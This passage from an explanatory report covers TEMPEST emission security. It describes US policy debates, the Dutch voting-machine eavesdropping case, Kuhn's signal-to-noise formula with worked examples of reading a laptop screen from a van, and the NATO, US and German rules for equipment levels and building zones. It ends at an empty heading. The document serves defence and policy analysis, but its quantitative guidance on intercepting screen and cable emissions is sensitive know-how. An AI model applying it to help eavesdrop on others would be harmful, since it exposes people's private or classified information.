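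GAO chose its sites partly because of industry complaints, so these examples can't show how common either problem was. It also left out overseas sites and the most sensitive intelligence. Still, the Defense Department broadly accepted the findings. According to GAO's record of its recommendations, a 1990 directive required evaluations before countermeasures above a certain cost.

By 1994 the argument had moved on to whether sites inside the United States needed protection at all. The Joint Security Commission's *Redefining Security* (1994), a report to the Secretary of Defense and the Director of Central Intelligence, advised against domestic TEMPEST countermeasures except in response to specific threat data, and then only with approval from the head of the department or agency. According to its chapter on physical security, the CIA's Inspector General called in 1991 for US intelligence agencies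 to review their domestic TEMPEST requirements against the actual threat. The outcome suggested that hundreds of millions of dollars had been spent guarding against a weakness that an enemy was very unlikely to exploit. In one building, two secret American programmes each demanded protection that only kept them from eavesdropping on each other, which doubled the cost of a renovation from $1.5 million to $3 million.

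The commission reasoned that a TEMPEST attack takes expertise, proximity and a lot of time, and that a foreign government wouldn't risk one on territory it didn't control. Some agencies disagreed and kept their countermeasures, arguing that the precautions discouraged attempts and that better technology would make attacks easier. Their point about technology looks stronger now, given what software radios can do. The commission also overstated its case. It called the domestic threat "minimal" and a few paragraphs later wrote of its "absence", but its chapter cites no search that looked for TEMPEST collection and found none.

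Shielding requirements may be tightening again. According to Adamo Security, a vendor with a commercial interest in shielding, the US Navy announced in July 2023 that all its new SCIFs must have radio shielding.

### The Dutch voting machines

In 2006, a few weeks before an election, the Netherlands had to answer many of the same questions in public about a civilian system. The campaign group We Don't Trust Voting Computers had obtained some Nedap voting machines, the most widely used make in the country. Gonggrijp, Hengeveld and colleagues (2006) reported for the group that a receiver several metres away could pick up signals revealing how people voted.

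The leak came from one accented letter in the name of a large party, the Christen-Democratisch Appèl. Displaying that letter slowed the software loop that refreshed the screen, so the machine's buzz on an AM radio dropped in pitch whenever the party's name appeared. Pieters's *Combatting electoral traces* describes the easy fix, which was to stop using special characters.

The intelligence service then tested the other make, a touch-screen machine from the former state printer Sdu, and found a much worse problem. Officiële Bekendmakingen's *Ballot printer*, later technical guidance from the Dutch government, explains that the graphics circuitry sent the screen image along the power-supply lines, which acted as antennas. A suitable receiver could reconstruct a very clear copy of the screen from tens of metres away. The responsible minister, Atzo Nicolaï, withdrew approval for the machines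 three weeks before the general election. DutchNews' *Voting computers banned in 35 districts* (2006) reported that this affected 1,200 machines, about a tenth of the national total. Amsterdam was among the places affected.

Most Nedap machines stayed in use, essentially because their signals could be picked up only within inspectable space. The government put the range of the Sdu machines at 40 metres and that of the Nedaps at about 5 metres, roughly the size of a polling station. (*New fraud concerns over Dutch ballot computers* (The Register, 2007) gave 20 to 30 metres for the Sdu machines.) Anybody who lingered inside a polling station with advanced equipment would attract attention, whereas someone in the street would not. The government had at first worried more about eavesdroppers inside the room, because someone outside could learn what the vote was but not who had cast it. Pieters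 argues that the shift in concern to eavesdroppers outside was partly due to what the laboratory could measure, since it can test a maximum range but not a minimum one. He also shows how 5 metres began as a description of the Nedap machines and became a limit for all future ones.

An Amsterdam court decertified the remaining Nedaps in October 2007 after the campaigners sued, according to *Netherlands*, a case study from the National Democratic Institute. An official commission had just proposed replacing voting machines with ballot printers, which would print each vote on paper for later counting. The printers needed emission limits too, and the commission suggested NATO's level B if the cost wasn't prohibitive. But the NATO limits are secret, so voters would have had to take them on trust.

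The government therefore hired a German company, GBS, to write a public standard. The standard made the vague 5-metre limit testable by specifying an antenna with an area of one square metre. It called for a 25-minute test of each machine, repeated every two years. One laboratory would have needed 50 weeks to test 10,000 machines, working about 83 hours a week. A prototype printer that met the requirements weighed over 100 kg. The government's experts concluded that the job required military-style control over every factor, which was neither realistic nor desirable in an election, and the government dropped the printer.

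The later guidance on ballot printers raises a deeper difficulty, which is that a vote contains very little information. Choosing one of 16 parties takes 4 bits, and if the choice stays on the screen for 4 seconds, the eavesdropper needs only 1 bit a second. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the highest rate C at which information can pass through a channel of bandwidth B:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

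Here S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. At a rate of 1 bit a second and a bandwidth of 50 MHz, S/N is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸. In theory, an eavesdropper who knew exactly what to look for could read a signal about 70 million times weaker than the noise. Accidental emissions are usually far harder to decode than in this ideal case. But a limit that protects an unknown email may not protect a choice from a short list, so a reviewer has to consider how much information the eavesdropper still needs.

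Supervising the area around a machine costs less than putting the machine in a 100 kg case. For Brazil's polling stations, Brito and colleagues recommend keeping voting machines away from walls that adjoin unsupervised spaces and teaching poll workers to recognize a software radio.

### How likely is an attack?

All of these decisions rest on a guess about how often anyone tries to collect emanations, and there is little public evidence. In a memo on TEMPEST released in March 2026 by the Office of Senator Ron Wyden (2026), the Congressional Research Service (CRS) points out that ordinary hacking is very successful and gives attackers the data directly, so they rarely need to collect it indirectly. The equipment for picking up emanations is easy to buy, but less is known about how much skill an attack takes or how well laboratory demonstrations carry over to real targets. The 1994 commission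 found that most past losses of secrets came from insiders with security clearances.

However, CRS also notes that a foreign service using a passive receiver avoids the risk of planting a sensor or malware that someone might find. A hacker may leave traces in a log, and a search may turn up a hidden microphone, but a receiver in a flat across the street leaves nothing at the target. Only a routine check of the surroundings revealed the antenna in Japan in 1962. The shortage of documented thefts is therefore weak evidence that thefts are rare.

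According to a 1995 memo attached to the NSTISSC instruction, NSA had drawn up a list of countries that were hostile to US interests and "are known to exploit compromising emanations". The evidence for this is secret, and the memo doesn't say how often these countries did so or whether they ever did it inside the United States. The memo is therefore compatible with the commission's view that the danger lay mostly abroad.

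The argument that attackers will find hacking easier than intercepting emanations is strong for an office computer on the internet, but much weaker for a machine that has no outside connection and is kept under guard among carefully vetted staff. Each easier route that the owner closes makes emanations relatively more attractive to an attacker, so the owners of the best-protected systems have the most reason to worry about emanations.

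CRS found no uniform federal policy on TEMPEST, but it used only unclassified sources, so what agencies actually do may differ. National policy 300 and instruction 7000 exist, but outsiders can't tell how consistently agencies apply them. CRS also found no law that requires manufacturers to address the problem across consumer goods. The memo suggests encryption as one defence, but this helps only while the data stay encrypted, and a screen, like the Bell mixer, has to handle plain text.

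Wyden and Representative Shontel Brown sent the memo to GAO (now the Government Accountability Office) on 4 March 2026 and asked for a new investigation. They want to know how large the threat is, whether the government's countermeasures work, what more the government could safely tell the public, and whether manufacturers should have to build protection into phones and computers. GAO's 1986 review examined whether the armed services followed the rules and spent sensibly, but not whether the countermeasures worked.

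## Calculating how far a signal can be read

Whether a countermeasure works depends on how strong the signal is at the nearest place an eavesdropper could put an antenna. Engineers estimate this with a link calculation, in which they subtract the losses along the way from the strength of the source and compare the result with the background noise. Kuhn's *Security Limits for Compromising Emanations* (2005) covers video signals picked up by radio and offers a public alternative to the secret government calculations.

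### The formula

Kuhn gives the eavesdropper's signal-to-noise ratio as:

S/N = (Ê × G_a × G_p) / (a_d × a_w × E_n × f_r)

The eavesdropper benefits from larger terms in the numerator and smaller terms in the denominator. Each term is a ratio or a field strength, so in decibels you add the numerator terms and subtract the denominator terms. Field strength is in dBµV/m, decibels relative to one microvolt per metre, so 40 dBµV/m is 100 microvolts per metre.

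| Symbol | Meaning | Kuhn's value |
|---|---|---|
| Ê | Strongest field the device may emit, at the test distance of 1 m | The unknown |
| G_a | Gain of the eavesdropper's antenna | 16 dB |
| G_p | Processing gain from averaging repeated frames | 15 dB |
| a_d | Loss from standing further away than the test distance | 30 dB |
| a_w | Loss in walls | 5 dB |
| E_n | Background radio noise at the eavesdropper's antenna | 27 dBµV/m |
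| f_r | Noise that the receiver adds | 10 dB |

Ê and E_n both depend on the receiver's bandwidth B, which Kuhn sets at 50 MHz. According to Kuhn's 2005 conference slides, text is generally readable when S/N is above 10 dB. Below 0 dB, neither a person nor software can recognise it.

### Distance, walls and their equivalence

The open-air rule gives a loss of 20 × log₁₀(d/d₀) decibels between a reference distance d₀ and a greater distance d. In the table, d₀ is 1 m. The last column gives the shielding needed for the same total loss if an eavesdropper could come within 8 m.

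| Distance | Loss relative to 1 m | Shielding needed at 8 m to match |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m | 18 dB | None |
| 20 m | 26 dB | 8 dB |
| 100 m | 40 dB | 22 dB |
| 1,000 m | 60 dB | 42 dB |

The last column applies equivalent free-space attenuation, which BSI's *The National Zoning Model of Emission Security* defines as the loss over a stated distance in open air, or any loss in the surroundings that weakens the signal as much. A shield that weakens the signal by A decibels multiplies the equivalent distance by 10^(A/20), so 20 dB multiplies it by ten. A computer 8 m from the fence, inside a cabin that provides 20 dB of shielding, is as well protected as an unshielded one 80 m from the fence. German officials can therefore express a building's protection in metres even when most of it comes from steel, and they use these distances to define the building's zones.

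Ordinary walls weaken a signal less than people tend to expect. Kuhn's survey of published measurements lists losses of 3.8 dB for a double plasterboard wall and 7 dB for 20 cm of concrete block, though another concrete wall reduced the signal by 13 dB. BSI states that only metal, such as a close-meshed steel mesh, shields efficiently, and that brick, glass, concrete and wood are no significant obstacle.

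Buildings differ in how much they weaken a signal. In a 1959 study at 35 and 150 MHz, the loss between outside and inside was between 5 and 45 dB in about 90% of measurements. Kuhn uses 5 dB because a limit should also protect people in the leakiest buildings. The loss also depends on the layout. At 900 MHz, one model for offices on the same floor gives a loss of 33 dB for every tenfold increase in distance, but only 18 dB along a corridor, where the walls guide the wave and can carry it slightly further than open air would. Signal strength indoors can also change by 20 dB within a metre, so an eavesdropper with a poor signal may only need to move the antenna.

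### Antenna, noise and averaging

Kuhn's calculation uses a group of six Yagi antennas, the type commonly used on rooftops for television reception. Tuned to 350 MHz, the group measures about 0.4 × 1.3 × 1.1 m and would fit behind a window or in a van. Its gain is 16 dB relative to an imaginary antenna that receives equally from all directions.

The noise figures come from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which publishes survey data on radio noise. Kuhn's longer report of 2003 converts them to field strength:

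E_n = F_a + 20 × log₁₀(f) + 10 × log₁₀(B) − 36.8

Here f and B are in MHz, and F_a is the noise from outside the receiver in decibels above the thermal noise of a resistor at room temperature. At a quiet rural site the result stays above about 10 dBµV/m for a bandwidth of 1 MHz, and widening the receiver to 50 MHz adds 17 dB. Above about 200 MHz the antenna's thermal noise dominates and rises with frequency. A business district is around 10 dB noisier than the countryside, so an eavesdropper there must be about three times closer.

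Averaging N frames improves the signal-to-noise ratio by 10 × log₁₀(N) dB, because each doubling of the number of frames added together raises the signal by 6 dB and the unrelated noise by only 3 dB. In Kuhn's slides, software reading text from a cathode-ray monitor 3 m away produced almost perfect output with 256 frames. With 16 frames, where the improvement is 12 dB smaller, it read "The quick brown fox" as "Ihc quick bcown fox".

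The more frames the eavesdropper averages, the more exactly he must match the target's frame rate. To keep the first and last frames aligned to within half a pixel, the relative error must be below 1/[2 × P × (N − 1)], where P is the number of pixels per frame, including blank ones, and N is the number of frames averaged. For a 1920 × 1080 display with 2.5 million pixels in total, the limit is about 6 parts per billion for 32 frames and 0.2 parts per billion for 1,024. Clock crystals drift by that much within seconds. Kuhn stops at 32 frames because he thinks an eavesdropper who still sees nothing after that many would struggle to aim the antenna and tune the receiver.

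An eavesdropper gets only one attempt at a signal that never repeats, such as a keystroke, and so cannot average out the noise. Laser printer signals partly repeat, because neighbouring lines of a printed page are so alike that averaging 16 of them gains 12 dB in signal-to-noise ratio and leaves the text readable.

### A worked example

The radiated power of Kuhn's Toshiba laptop, about 150 billionths of a watt, corresponds to 67 dBµV/m at 1 m. Suppose an eavesdropper sits in a van 30 m away with the Yagi group, and the building takes off only 5 dB. At the laptop's 350 MHz the thermal noise is 31 dBµV/m, a little above the value in Kuhn's table. With 32 frames:

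S/N = 67 + 16 + 15 − 30 − 5 − 31 − 10 = 22 dB

The text is readable with 12 dB to spare, so in open air the van could move back to about 120 m. The next table shows the effect of changing one or two assumptions at a time.

| Change | S/N | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 dB | Readable |
| 1 frame | 7 dB | Doubtful |
| 1,024 frames | 37 dB | Readable |
| 5 MHz bandwidth | 12 dB | Strong enough, but blurred |
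| 5 MHz bandwidth and 1 frame | −3 dB | Unreadable |
| Antenna without gain | 6 dB | Doubtful |
| Building takes off 45 dB | −18 dB | Unreadable |

Cutting the bandwidth to a tenth lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by at most 10 dB, because the voltage of a short pulse falls by 20 dB and the noise falls by 10 dB. Averaging 1,024 frames instead of one, which takes about 14 seconds of this laptop's signal, has a larger effect and raises the ratio by 30 dB. The building makes the largest difference, 40 dB. Its owner can measure that effect but can only guess how long an eavesdropper will record.

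S/N leaves out the blurring that a narrow bandwidth causes. At 5 MHz, each pulse spreads over at least seven of the laptop's pixels. Tanaka estimates the effect in bits in *Electromagnetic Security* (2011), a paper from Japan's national communications research institute. A black-and-white 800 × 600 image at 60 frames a second contains 29 million bits a second. With a probe against a laptop, a 10 MHz receiver could take in about 28 million bits a second and a 20 MHz receiver about 101 million. Even the 10 MHz receiver gave a fairly clear picture without averaging.

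Kuhn's own measurement provides a rough check on the formula. He easily read the laptop from 10 m away, but for those conditions the formula gives 8 or 9 dB, just short of the threshold for readable text. In this case, the formula slightly underestimated what an eavesdropper could read.

### Kuhn's limits and the civil ones

To set a limit, Kuhn requires S/N to be no more than 0 dB and solves for the emitted field:

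Ê = 0 + 30 + 5 + 27 + 10 − 16 − 15 = 41 dBµV/m

That is for a bandwidth of 50 MHz, measured 1 m from the device. The equivalent limits are 21 dBµV/m at 5 MHz and 7 dBµV/m at 1 MHz. To protect against someone in a neighbouring room 3 m away, he would lower them by another 10 dB. (The shorter distance alone would call for 20 dB, but he allows for 10 dB more noise in a city.)

CISPR 22, the international interference standard that Kuhn used for comparison, limits household equipment to 30 dBµV/m at 10 m between 30 and 230 MHz, measured in a bandwidth of 120 kHz. This limit is about 20 dB below the 50 to 60 dBµV/m that broadcasters try to provide, so that a computer 10 m away won't spoil reception. The test receiver also weights pulses by how much they would annoy a listener. An eavesdropper can use a quiet frequency, where the signal only has to stand out against the noise.

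Converting the CISPR limit to a bandwidth of 5 MHz adds 32 dB, and moving the antenna in to 1 m adds another 20 dB. The result is 82 dBµV/m, compared with Kuhn's 21 dBµV/m. The 61 dB difference corresponds to a factor of about 1,100 in distance. The table compares both values with the limit for mobile Army and Navy equipment in MIL-STD-461E, an American military interference standard.

| Limit | Field at 1 m in a 1 MHz bandwidth | Peak radiated power in a 50 MHz bandwidth |
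|---|---|---|
| CISPR 22, household equipment | 68 dBµV/m | 0.5 milliwatts |
| MIL-STD-461E | 44 dBµV/m | 2 microwatts |
| Kuhn's proposal | 7 dBµV/m | 0.3 nanowatts |

Kuhn concludes that a device can meet the civil limit, CISPR 22, and still emit pulses that someone could, in ideal conditions, receive kilometres away. But few devices emit data right up to that limit. The displays that gave Kuhn clear readings radiated between 10 and 240 nanowatts, at least 2,000 times less than CISPR 22 allows and 30 to 800 times (15 to 29 dB) more than his own proposed limit. A device emitting at the CISPR 22 limit would exceed his proposed limit by 61 dB, so a shield of about 60 dB would cover the worst case.

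Kuhn's limit may be too lenient at lower frequencies because he multiplies the background noise by the receiver's noise, whereas ITU's *Radio noise* (2021) adds them. With his own figures, multiplying overstates the eavesdropper's total noise by about 9 dB at 30 MHz and 5 dB at 100 MHz, but by less than 1 dB at 200 MHz. From 100 MHz to 1 GHz, his paper lets the limit rise in proportion to frequency, or by 20 dB, while his slides let it rise by only 10 dB. The noise formula gives a rise of about 13 dB, which is closer to the slides.

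No public emission-security standard existed when Kuhn wrote. In 2011 the ITU published one for telecommunication equipment, *Test methods and guide against information leaks through unintentional electromagnetic emissions*. Under it, an owner can either reduce the equipment's emissions or shield the site, the same trade-off that equivalent free-space attenuation expresses.

### Where the calculation fails

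The open-air rule holds only beyond about a sixth of a wavelength from the source. That distance is 14 cm at 350 MHz but 48 m at 1 MHz, so a whole building may lie within it. Closer in, the field changes faster with distance. American rules in the eCFR, the online federal code, convert measurements using 20 dB per tenfold change in distance, but the FCC's rules on broadband over power lines use 40 dB for frequencies below 30 MHz. At that rate, a signal that looks harmless at 10 m is 40 dB stronger at 1 m, and 20 dB of shielding reduces the distance at which a signal can be read by a factor of only about three instead of ten.

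Distance calculations for open air do not apply to signals carried along cables. Tanaka's group clamped a probe on a computer's power lead, first 30 cm from the machine and then beyond a 30 m extension cable. In open air the signal would have dropped by 40 dB between those distances, but the group found no difference. The text was generally legible at both points, even though it was set in a typeface designed to resist eavesdropping. One of the targets was an IBM laptop that the group had failed to read with an antenna 4 m away. Tanaka adds that window frames, metal door frames and air-conditioning pipes can also act as antennas.

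For conductors, Kuhn's 2003 report therefore uses a separate formula with no distance in it:

S/N = (Û × G_p) / (a_c × U_n × f_r)

Û is the signal voltage leaving the device, U_n is the noise voltage on the line and a_c is the loss along the wiring. A study of homes in and around New York found that a_c averaged about 10 dB between two sockets on the same circuit and 40 dB between different circuits, but it could vary by 60 dB with frequency. Using 10 dB for the wiring loss and 40 dBµV for the noise, Kuhn calculates a limit of 45 dBµV for a 50 MHz bandwidth. That is about 57 dB stricter than CISPR 22 for power cables and 71 dB stricter for communication cables. This limit is much less certain than the one for radio because the wiring figure comes from only four homes.

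The eavesdropper's equipment is the other weak point, because it keeps improving after the standard is fixed. Kuhn's 10 dB of receiver noise describes a particular TEMPEST receiver, and memory limited his recordings to between 10 and 100 frames. A minute of signal at 50 million one-byte samples a second now takes up 3 gigabytes, which fits on any laptop. Suppose an eavesdropper averages 1,024 frames and uses a receiver that adds only 2 dB of noise. By the formula he gains 23 dB, and a device exactly at Kuhn's limit, unreadable at 30 m, becomes readable out to about 130 m. (The quieter receiver helps mainly above 200 MHz, where less noise comes from outside.)

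Software can also lower the signal-to-noise ratio at which text becomes readable. Kuhn expected character recognition to gain only a few decibels, because letters such as c and e differ in few pixels. The neural network that Fernández and colleagues trained made far more of the text readable without changing the antenna or the radio. Kuhn's formula has no term for this improvement.

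## Matching equipment levels to building zones under NATO, US and German rules

The official standards rate devices and rooms separately because an agency can't run a full link calculation for every device at every desk. A laboratory rates the device by how much it emits, and a survey team rates the room by how much a signal weakens before it reaches the edge of the inspectable space. A device that emits more needs more shielding or more distance from that edge.

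BSI treats the equipment and zone ratings as inseparable because the aim is to limit the signal that an eavesdropper can receive at the boundary. A device that emits 14 dB more than another therefore needs 14 dB more signal loss, either from shielding or from being placed five times as far from the boundary. Because the ratings are separate, a laboratory can test devices and a survey team can assess rooms without knowing which device will go in which room.

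*TEMPEST standards and guides* (Alcaras and Gaeng, 2024) divides the French, NATO and EU standards into rules for testing equipment, zoning buildings and installing equipment. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, sets out the order of work in its *Instruction interministérielle n° 300 relative à la protection contre les signaux compromettants* (2014). An agency determines how sensitive its information is, zones the room, chooses equipment to suit both, and then follows the installation rules for that equipment. If it can't do this, it can have the whole system evaluated on site or placed in a shielded room.

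### NATO's levels and their EU counterparts

SDIP-27, NATO's test standard, has three levels, and Level A is the strictest. The table shows the older NATO standards and the American levels listed beside these three levels in *Shielding Standards*, a guide by the vendor Interelectronix.

| SDIP-27 level | Earlier NATO standard | US level | Title |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | AMSG 720B | I | Compromising Emanations Laboratory Test Standard |
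| B | AMSG 788A | II | Laboratory Test Standard for Protected Facility Equipment |
| C | AMSG 784 | III | Laboratory Test Standard for Tactical Mobile Equipment/Systems |

Laboratory tests determine a device's level. Tests for the American levels follow NSA's *Compromising Emanations Laboratory Test Requirements, Electromagnetics* (1992). France adds a category D for prototypes and modified commercial equipment, and even a change of cabling counts as a modification. Category D equipment protects information least, so it needs a shielded cabinet or room.

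SDIP-28 covers the building. Its predecessor, AMSG 799B, set out how to measure attenuation and sort the rooms inside a security perimeter into Zones 0 to 3, with Zone 0 the least protected. French rules also treat Zone 0 as the least protected but stop at Zone 2.

The European Union has parallel documents. The Council of the European Union's *Information Assurance Security Guidelines on Accreditation of EU TEMPEST Companies* (2012) cites IASG 7-03 for equipment levels A, B and C, and IASG 7-02 for Equipment Zones 1 and 2. IASG 7-03 was still unfinished in 2012, so companies could use NATO's test methods and limits in the meantime. The EU aims to keep its rules compatible with NATO's, so the two sets of levels are probably close. In the Council's 2019 edition of the guidelines, protection rests either on zoning combined with tested equipment or on a shielded enclosure.

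Most of the underlying documents are not public, as their markings show.

| Subject | NATO | EU | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment tests and limits | SDIP-27, Confidential | IASG 7-03, Confidential | Uses SDIP-27 |
| Zoning | SDIP-28, Restricted | IASG 7-02, Restricted | Directive 495, restricted distribution |
| Installation | SDIP-29, Restricted | IASG 7-01, Restricted | Directive 485, restricted distribution |

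Outsiders can learn the names of the ratings and how they relate to each other, but not the emission limits or the exact attenuation a room needs at each frequency. Similarly, Germany's BSI classifies part of its test basis and discloses it only to manufacturers that show a legitimate interest and meet security requirements.

The limits may also have changed. ANSSI's 2014 list and the EU's 2019 guidelines both cite the first version of SDIP-27, which dates from December 2009. But the firewall maker Stormshield announced that ANSSI had rated some of its products at Level B under SDIP-27/3, evidently a later edition.

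### The German table

According to BSI, German rules require an agency to use emission-tested products and to zone the buildings where it runs them. BSI's public document *Availability of shielded devices* shows which equipment levels match which zones. The distances below are measured from the device to the edge of the controlled area. They are equivalent free-space distances, so shielding can compensate for a shorter physical distance.

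| Building zone | Equivalent distance | Minimum device for Secret | Minimum device for Confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zone 0 | Over 8 m, up to 20 m | Level A device | Zone 1 device |
| Zone 1 | Over 20 m, up to 100 m | Zone 1 device | Zone 2 device |
| Zone 2 | Over 100 m, up to 1,000 m | Zone 2 device | Zone 3 device |
| Zone 3 | Over 1,000 m | Zone 3 device | Zone 3 device |

Although the emission limits are secret, the table allows a rough estimate of how far apart they are. Suppose each class of device is just quiet enough for Secret information at the near edge of its zone, and signals fade as they do in open air. A Zone 1 device could then emit 8 dB more than a Level A device, a Zone 2 device 14 dB more than a Zone 1 device, and a Zone 3 device another 20 dB, for a total range of 42 dB.

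An agency that handles only Confidential material can use equipment from the next noisier class in Zones 0, 1 and 2, so it is allowed to let 8, 14 or 20 dB more signal reach the boundary. In Zone 3 there is no noisier class.

Unlike the other classes, Level A has very strict limits on signals that leave along cables as well as on radiation, so a Level A device can work where the open-air loss and the loss along the wiring are both small. The extra engineering makes it noticeably more expensive. According to BSI's *Glossary*, encryption hardware generally has to meet the same requirements.

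BSI reports that many unmodified commercial devices already meet the Zone 3 requirements. Kuhn's measurements are consistent with this. He designed his proposed limit for an eavesdropper 30 m away, and the displays that he could read clearly had emissions 15 to 29 dB above it. By the open-air rule, they would need to be about 170 to 850 m from an eavesdropper. If the German limits resemble his, those displays would pass as Zone 3 devices but fail as Zone 2 devices. Every individual device must still pass an emission test before it handles classified information.

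### The American matrix

NSTISSAM TEMPEST/2-95, the US installation manual that NSTISSC issued in 1995, arranges equipment and facilities in a grid. Each letter in the grid stands for a set of installation recommendations, such as distances between red and black equipment.

| Red equipment | Facility Zone A, or under 20 m of inspectable space | Facility Zone B, or 20 to 100 m | Facility Zone C, or over 100 m |
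|---|---|---|---|
| Level I (Zone A) | A | D | G |
| Level II (Zone B) | B, possible hazard | E | H |
| Level III and all other red equipment (Zone C) | C, possible hazard | F, possible hazard | I |

The distances apply to facilities where nobody has measured how well the structure weakens signals. If a survey team has measured this, the results determine the facility's zone instead.

The manual warns of possible TEMPEST hazards for Level II equipment in a Zone A facility and for Level III or untested equipment in Zones A and B. In each case, the equipment's emissions are too strong for the zone. The German rules follow the same principle, but their table sets minimum requirements. The American manual leaves more to an expert, the CTTA, who can accept a flagged combination, add filters or shielding, or ask for tests. Only the recommendations that the CTTA selects apply.

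The American table doesn't include classification level because the reviewer has already considered it when deciding whether the site needs countermeasures. In the German table, classification level changes the required equipment level in three of the four zones.

The grid also stops at 100 m, beyond which it gives no hazard warning even for untested equipment. A German agency handling Secret material, by contrast, needs a Zone 2 device out to 1,000 m. By Kuhn's calculation, 100 m of open ground would not have been enough to protect any of the displays he read clearly. However, he assumes a capable eavesdropper with a directional antenna, and American reviewers consider separately whether one is likely to be present. The 1995 grid may also be out of date, because CNSSAM TEMPEST/01-13 is a more recent American document on installation.

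### Names that mislead

In the American scheme, Zone A equipment is the quietest and a Zone A facility is the least protective. The letters are assigned this way so that equipment can be matched to a facility with the same letter. For example, Zone B equipment is quiet enough for a Zone B facility.

The definitions of the American equipment zones also include a Zone D, for equipment that exceeds the Level III limits. The grid has no row for it and puts such equipment with Zone C. (In the public transcription, the heading of recommendation F pairs Zone C with Level II. The grid has Level III, which must be right.)

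German device names can also mislead, because BSI's glossary defines a "Zone 1 device" as one for Zones 1 to 3, a Zone 2 device as one for Zones 2 and 3, and a Zone 3 device as one for Zone 3 alone. These definitions apply to Secret material. For Confidential material, the table allows each device one zone closer to the boundary, so a Zone 1 device may also be used in Zone 0.

The French term *équipement zone 1* sounds like the German one but is defined differently. According to ANSSI, it means that a device meets the Level B limits for electric radiation only, and *équipement zone 2* means the same for Level C. Laboratories award these labels without testing the emissions that travel along cables, so a full Level B device is the safer choice near wiring that the agency doesn't control.

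Vendors' tables are another source of confusion because their distances only partly match the German zones. Interelectronix associates Level A with an attacker in the next room, 1 m away, Level B with one about 20 m away and Level C with one 100 m away. *What Is TEMPEST?*, from the display vendor AG Neovo, gives almost the same distances. The 20 and 100 m figures match the near edges of German Zones 1 and 2, but the German table has nothing at 1 m. Its nearest zone starts beyond 8 m, where a signal in open air is 18 dB weaker than at 1 m. NATO's classified text may well be based on an attacker 1 m away, but a German agency still needs BSI's approval to put a Level A device against a neighbour's wall.

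Another Interelectronix page gives two conflicting sets of zone labels. One table pairs Levels A, B and C with Zones 0, 1 and 2, which would put Zone 1 at 20 m, but a list further down labels Zone 1 as 1 m, Zone 2 as 20 m and Zone 3 as 100 m. A planner who followed the list might put a German Zone 2 device in a room 30 m from the fence. For Secret information, the official table requires a Zone 1 device there. Zone 2 devices are for distances over 100 m, so the signal at the fence could be about 10 dB too strong.

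### Zoning a building

Surveyors must set the boundary before rating anything. BSI's *Division of buildings and properties into zones* places it at the fence, or at the building's outer walls if a single-user property has no fence. In the United States, the site's approval authorities define the inspectable space and a CTTA approves it. In France, the official responsible for the site's information security defines a security zone, which must have permanent measures to detect and prevent eavesdropping.

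The shortest distance to the boundary matters most. BSI describes the minimum space around a device as a sphere, so floors and ceilings count as much as walls. If a computer is 40 m from the nearest fence but only 5 m above a car park that the public can enter, the relevant distance is 5 m.

The next job is to find out how much a signal weakens between the room and the boundary. In the American method, surveyors measure radio signals in four test bands between 10 MHz and 1 GHz and compare the results with a reference measurement, for which they place two antennas 20 m apart in an open field. If the signal from the building is ΔL decibels weaker than the reference, the open-air rule gives an equivalent distance of:

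d = 20 m × 10^(ΔL/20)

A signal as strong as the reference corresponds to 20 m, the border between Facility Zones A and B, and one 14 dB weaker corresponds to 100 m, the border between B and C. The official criteria are in the American zoning procedure, NSTISSAM TEMPEST/2-92, and may be more complicated. The open-air rule should work fairly well for the reference, since 20 m is about four times the distance at which the rule starts to hold at 10 MHz.

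Results can differ between bands because a building may weaken one frequency much more than another. Using the lowest result is prudent because an eavesdropper can choose which frequency to intercept. One reading per room is weak evidence when the signal can change by 20 dB within a metre. Measurements that stop at 1 GHz can't show how well the building weakens higher frequencies.

French surveyors measure each room and map the building's natural attenuation. Two rooms on the same corridor can fall into different zones, so an agency can put the equipment with the strongest emissions in the room with more attenuation. This may save it from buying lower-emission equipment or shielding the whole building.

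Without measurements, an agency can estimate the attenuation from distance. BSI starts from the size of the controlled area and the buildings on it. If a room is 12 m from the boundary, a wall that attenuated the signal by 5 dB would raise the room's equivalent distance to 21 m and move it from German Zone 0 into Zone 1. That would be weak grounds for buying a cheaper computer, because the same wall might attenuate another frequency by only 2 dB. It is safer to rely on distance alone and treat any attenuation from the wall as a margin.

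Pipes and cables need a separate inspection because a radio measurement doesn't show what signals they conduct out of the building. A heating pipe that runs into a neighbour's cellar, for example, can leak signals even if the zone rating is correct for radiation. According to ANSSI, radiated signals can travel up to a few tens of metres and conducted signals up to several hundred. French zoning covers only radiation, and a separate directive covers conduction. In Germany, the agency must have sole control over the power cables, air-conditioning ducts and metal pipes throughout the controlled area.

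Where a pipe or duct is likely to carry signals into an uncontrolled area, the usual American remedy is a non-conductive section at the boundary of the inspectable space. But building codes may forbid some materials in sprinkler or pressurised systems, and electricians have to bond some metalwork to the building for safety, so NSTISSC puts those codes first. Moving the equipment away from the pipe or duct may be simpler.

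Once the surveyors have assigned a zone, the agency can choose equipment for the room. The zone is valid only while the boundary and the building stay the same. French agencies must keep the zoning results on file and have the site audited again after any significant change. If an agency gave up part of its car park, it would need to check the zone of every room on that side of the building.

### Less than 8 metres, and shared buildings

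The German table covers only distances beyond 8 m. If the controlled area doesn't include a sphere of at least that radius around the device, BSI treats the case as particularly risky and decides it individually after a detailed examination. A Level A device isn't automatically enough in such cases. Under the American manual, additional precautions may be necessary if a site has less than 8 m of inspectable space or shares a wall, floor or ceiling with an area that can't be inspected, and the planner must ask the CTTA. French rules require a shielded room when uncontrolled surroundings are so close that zoning measurements would be pointless or impossible.

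Small errors also matter more at short range. Moving a desk from 8 m to 4 m from the boundary raises the signal there by 6 dB, whereas moving it 4 m closer from 80 m raises it by less than half a decibel. The open-air rule is less reliable at short range too, and at 8 m it holds only above about 6 MHz.

A shared building is a problem even when the nearest tenant is more than 8 m away, because the boundary runs through the building and the agency doesn't control all the wiring and pipes. If the infrastructure doesn't meet the requirements of the German zoning model, the agency must either use Level A devices, with the prescribed minimum distances and installation rules, or put Zone 1, 2 or 3 devices inside a shielded enclosure. The enclosure must meet the requirements for the corresponding building zone and have filters on every outgoing line, including power and data.

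Choosing Level A makes sense because it limits conducted signals. For example, an agency in the middle of a large office tower might have 25 m of its own space around its computers in every direction, including about eight storeys above and eight below. Radio distance alone might put it in Zone 1. But if its power circuits also serve a law firm at the end of the corridor, an eavesdropper there might be able to pick up signals from a wall socket.

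### A worked example

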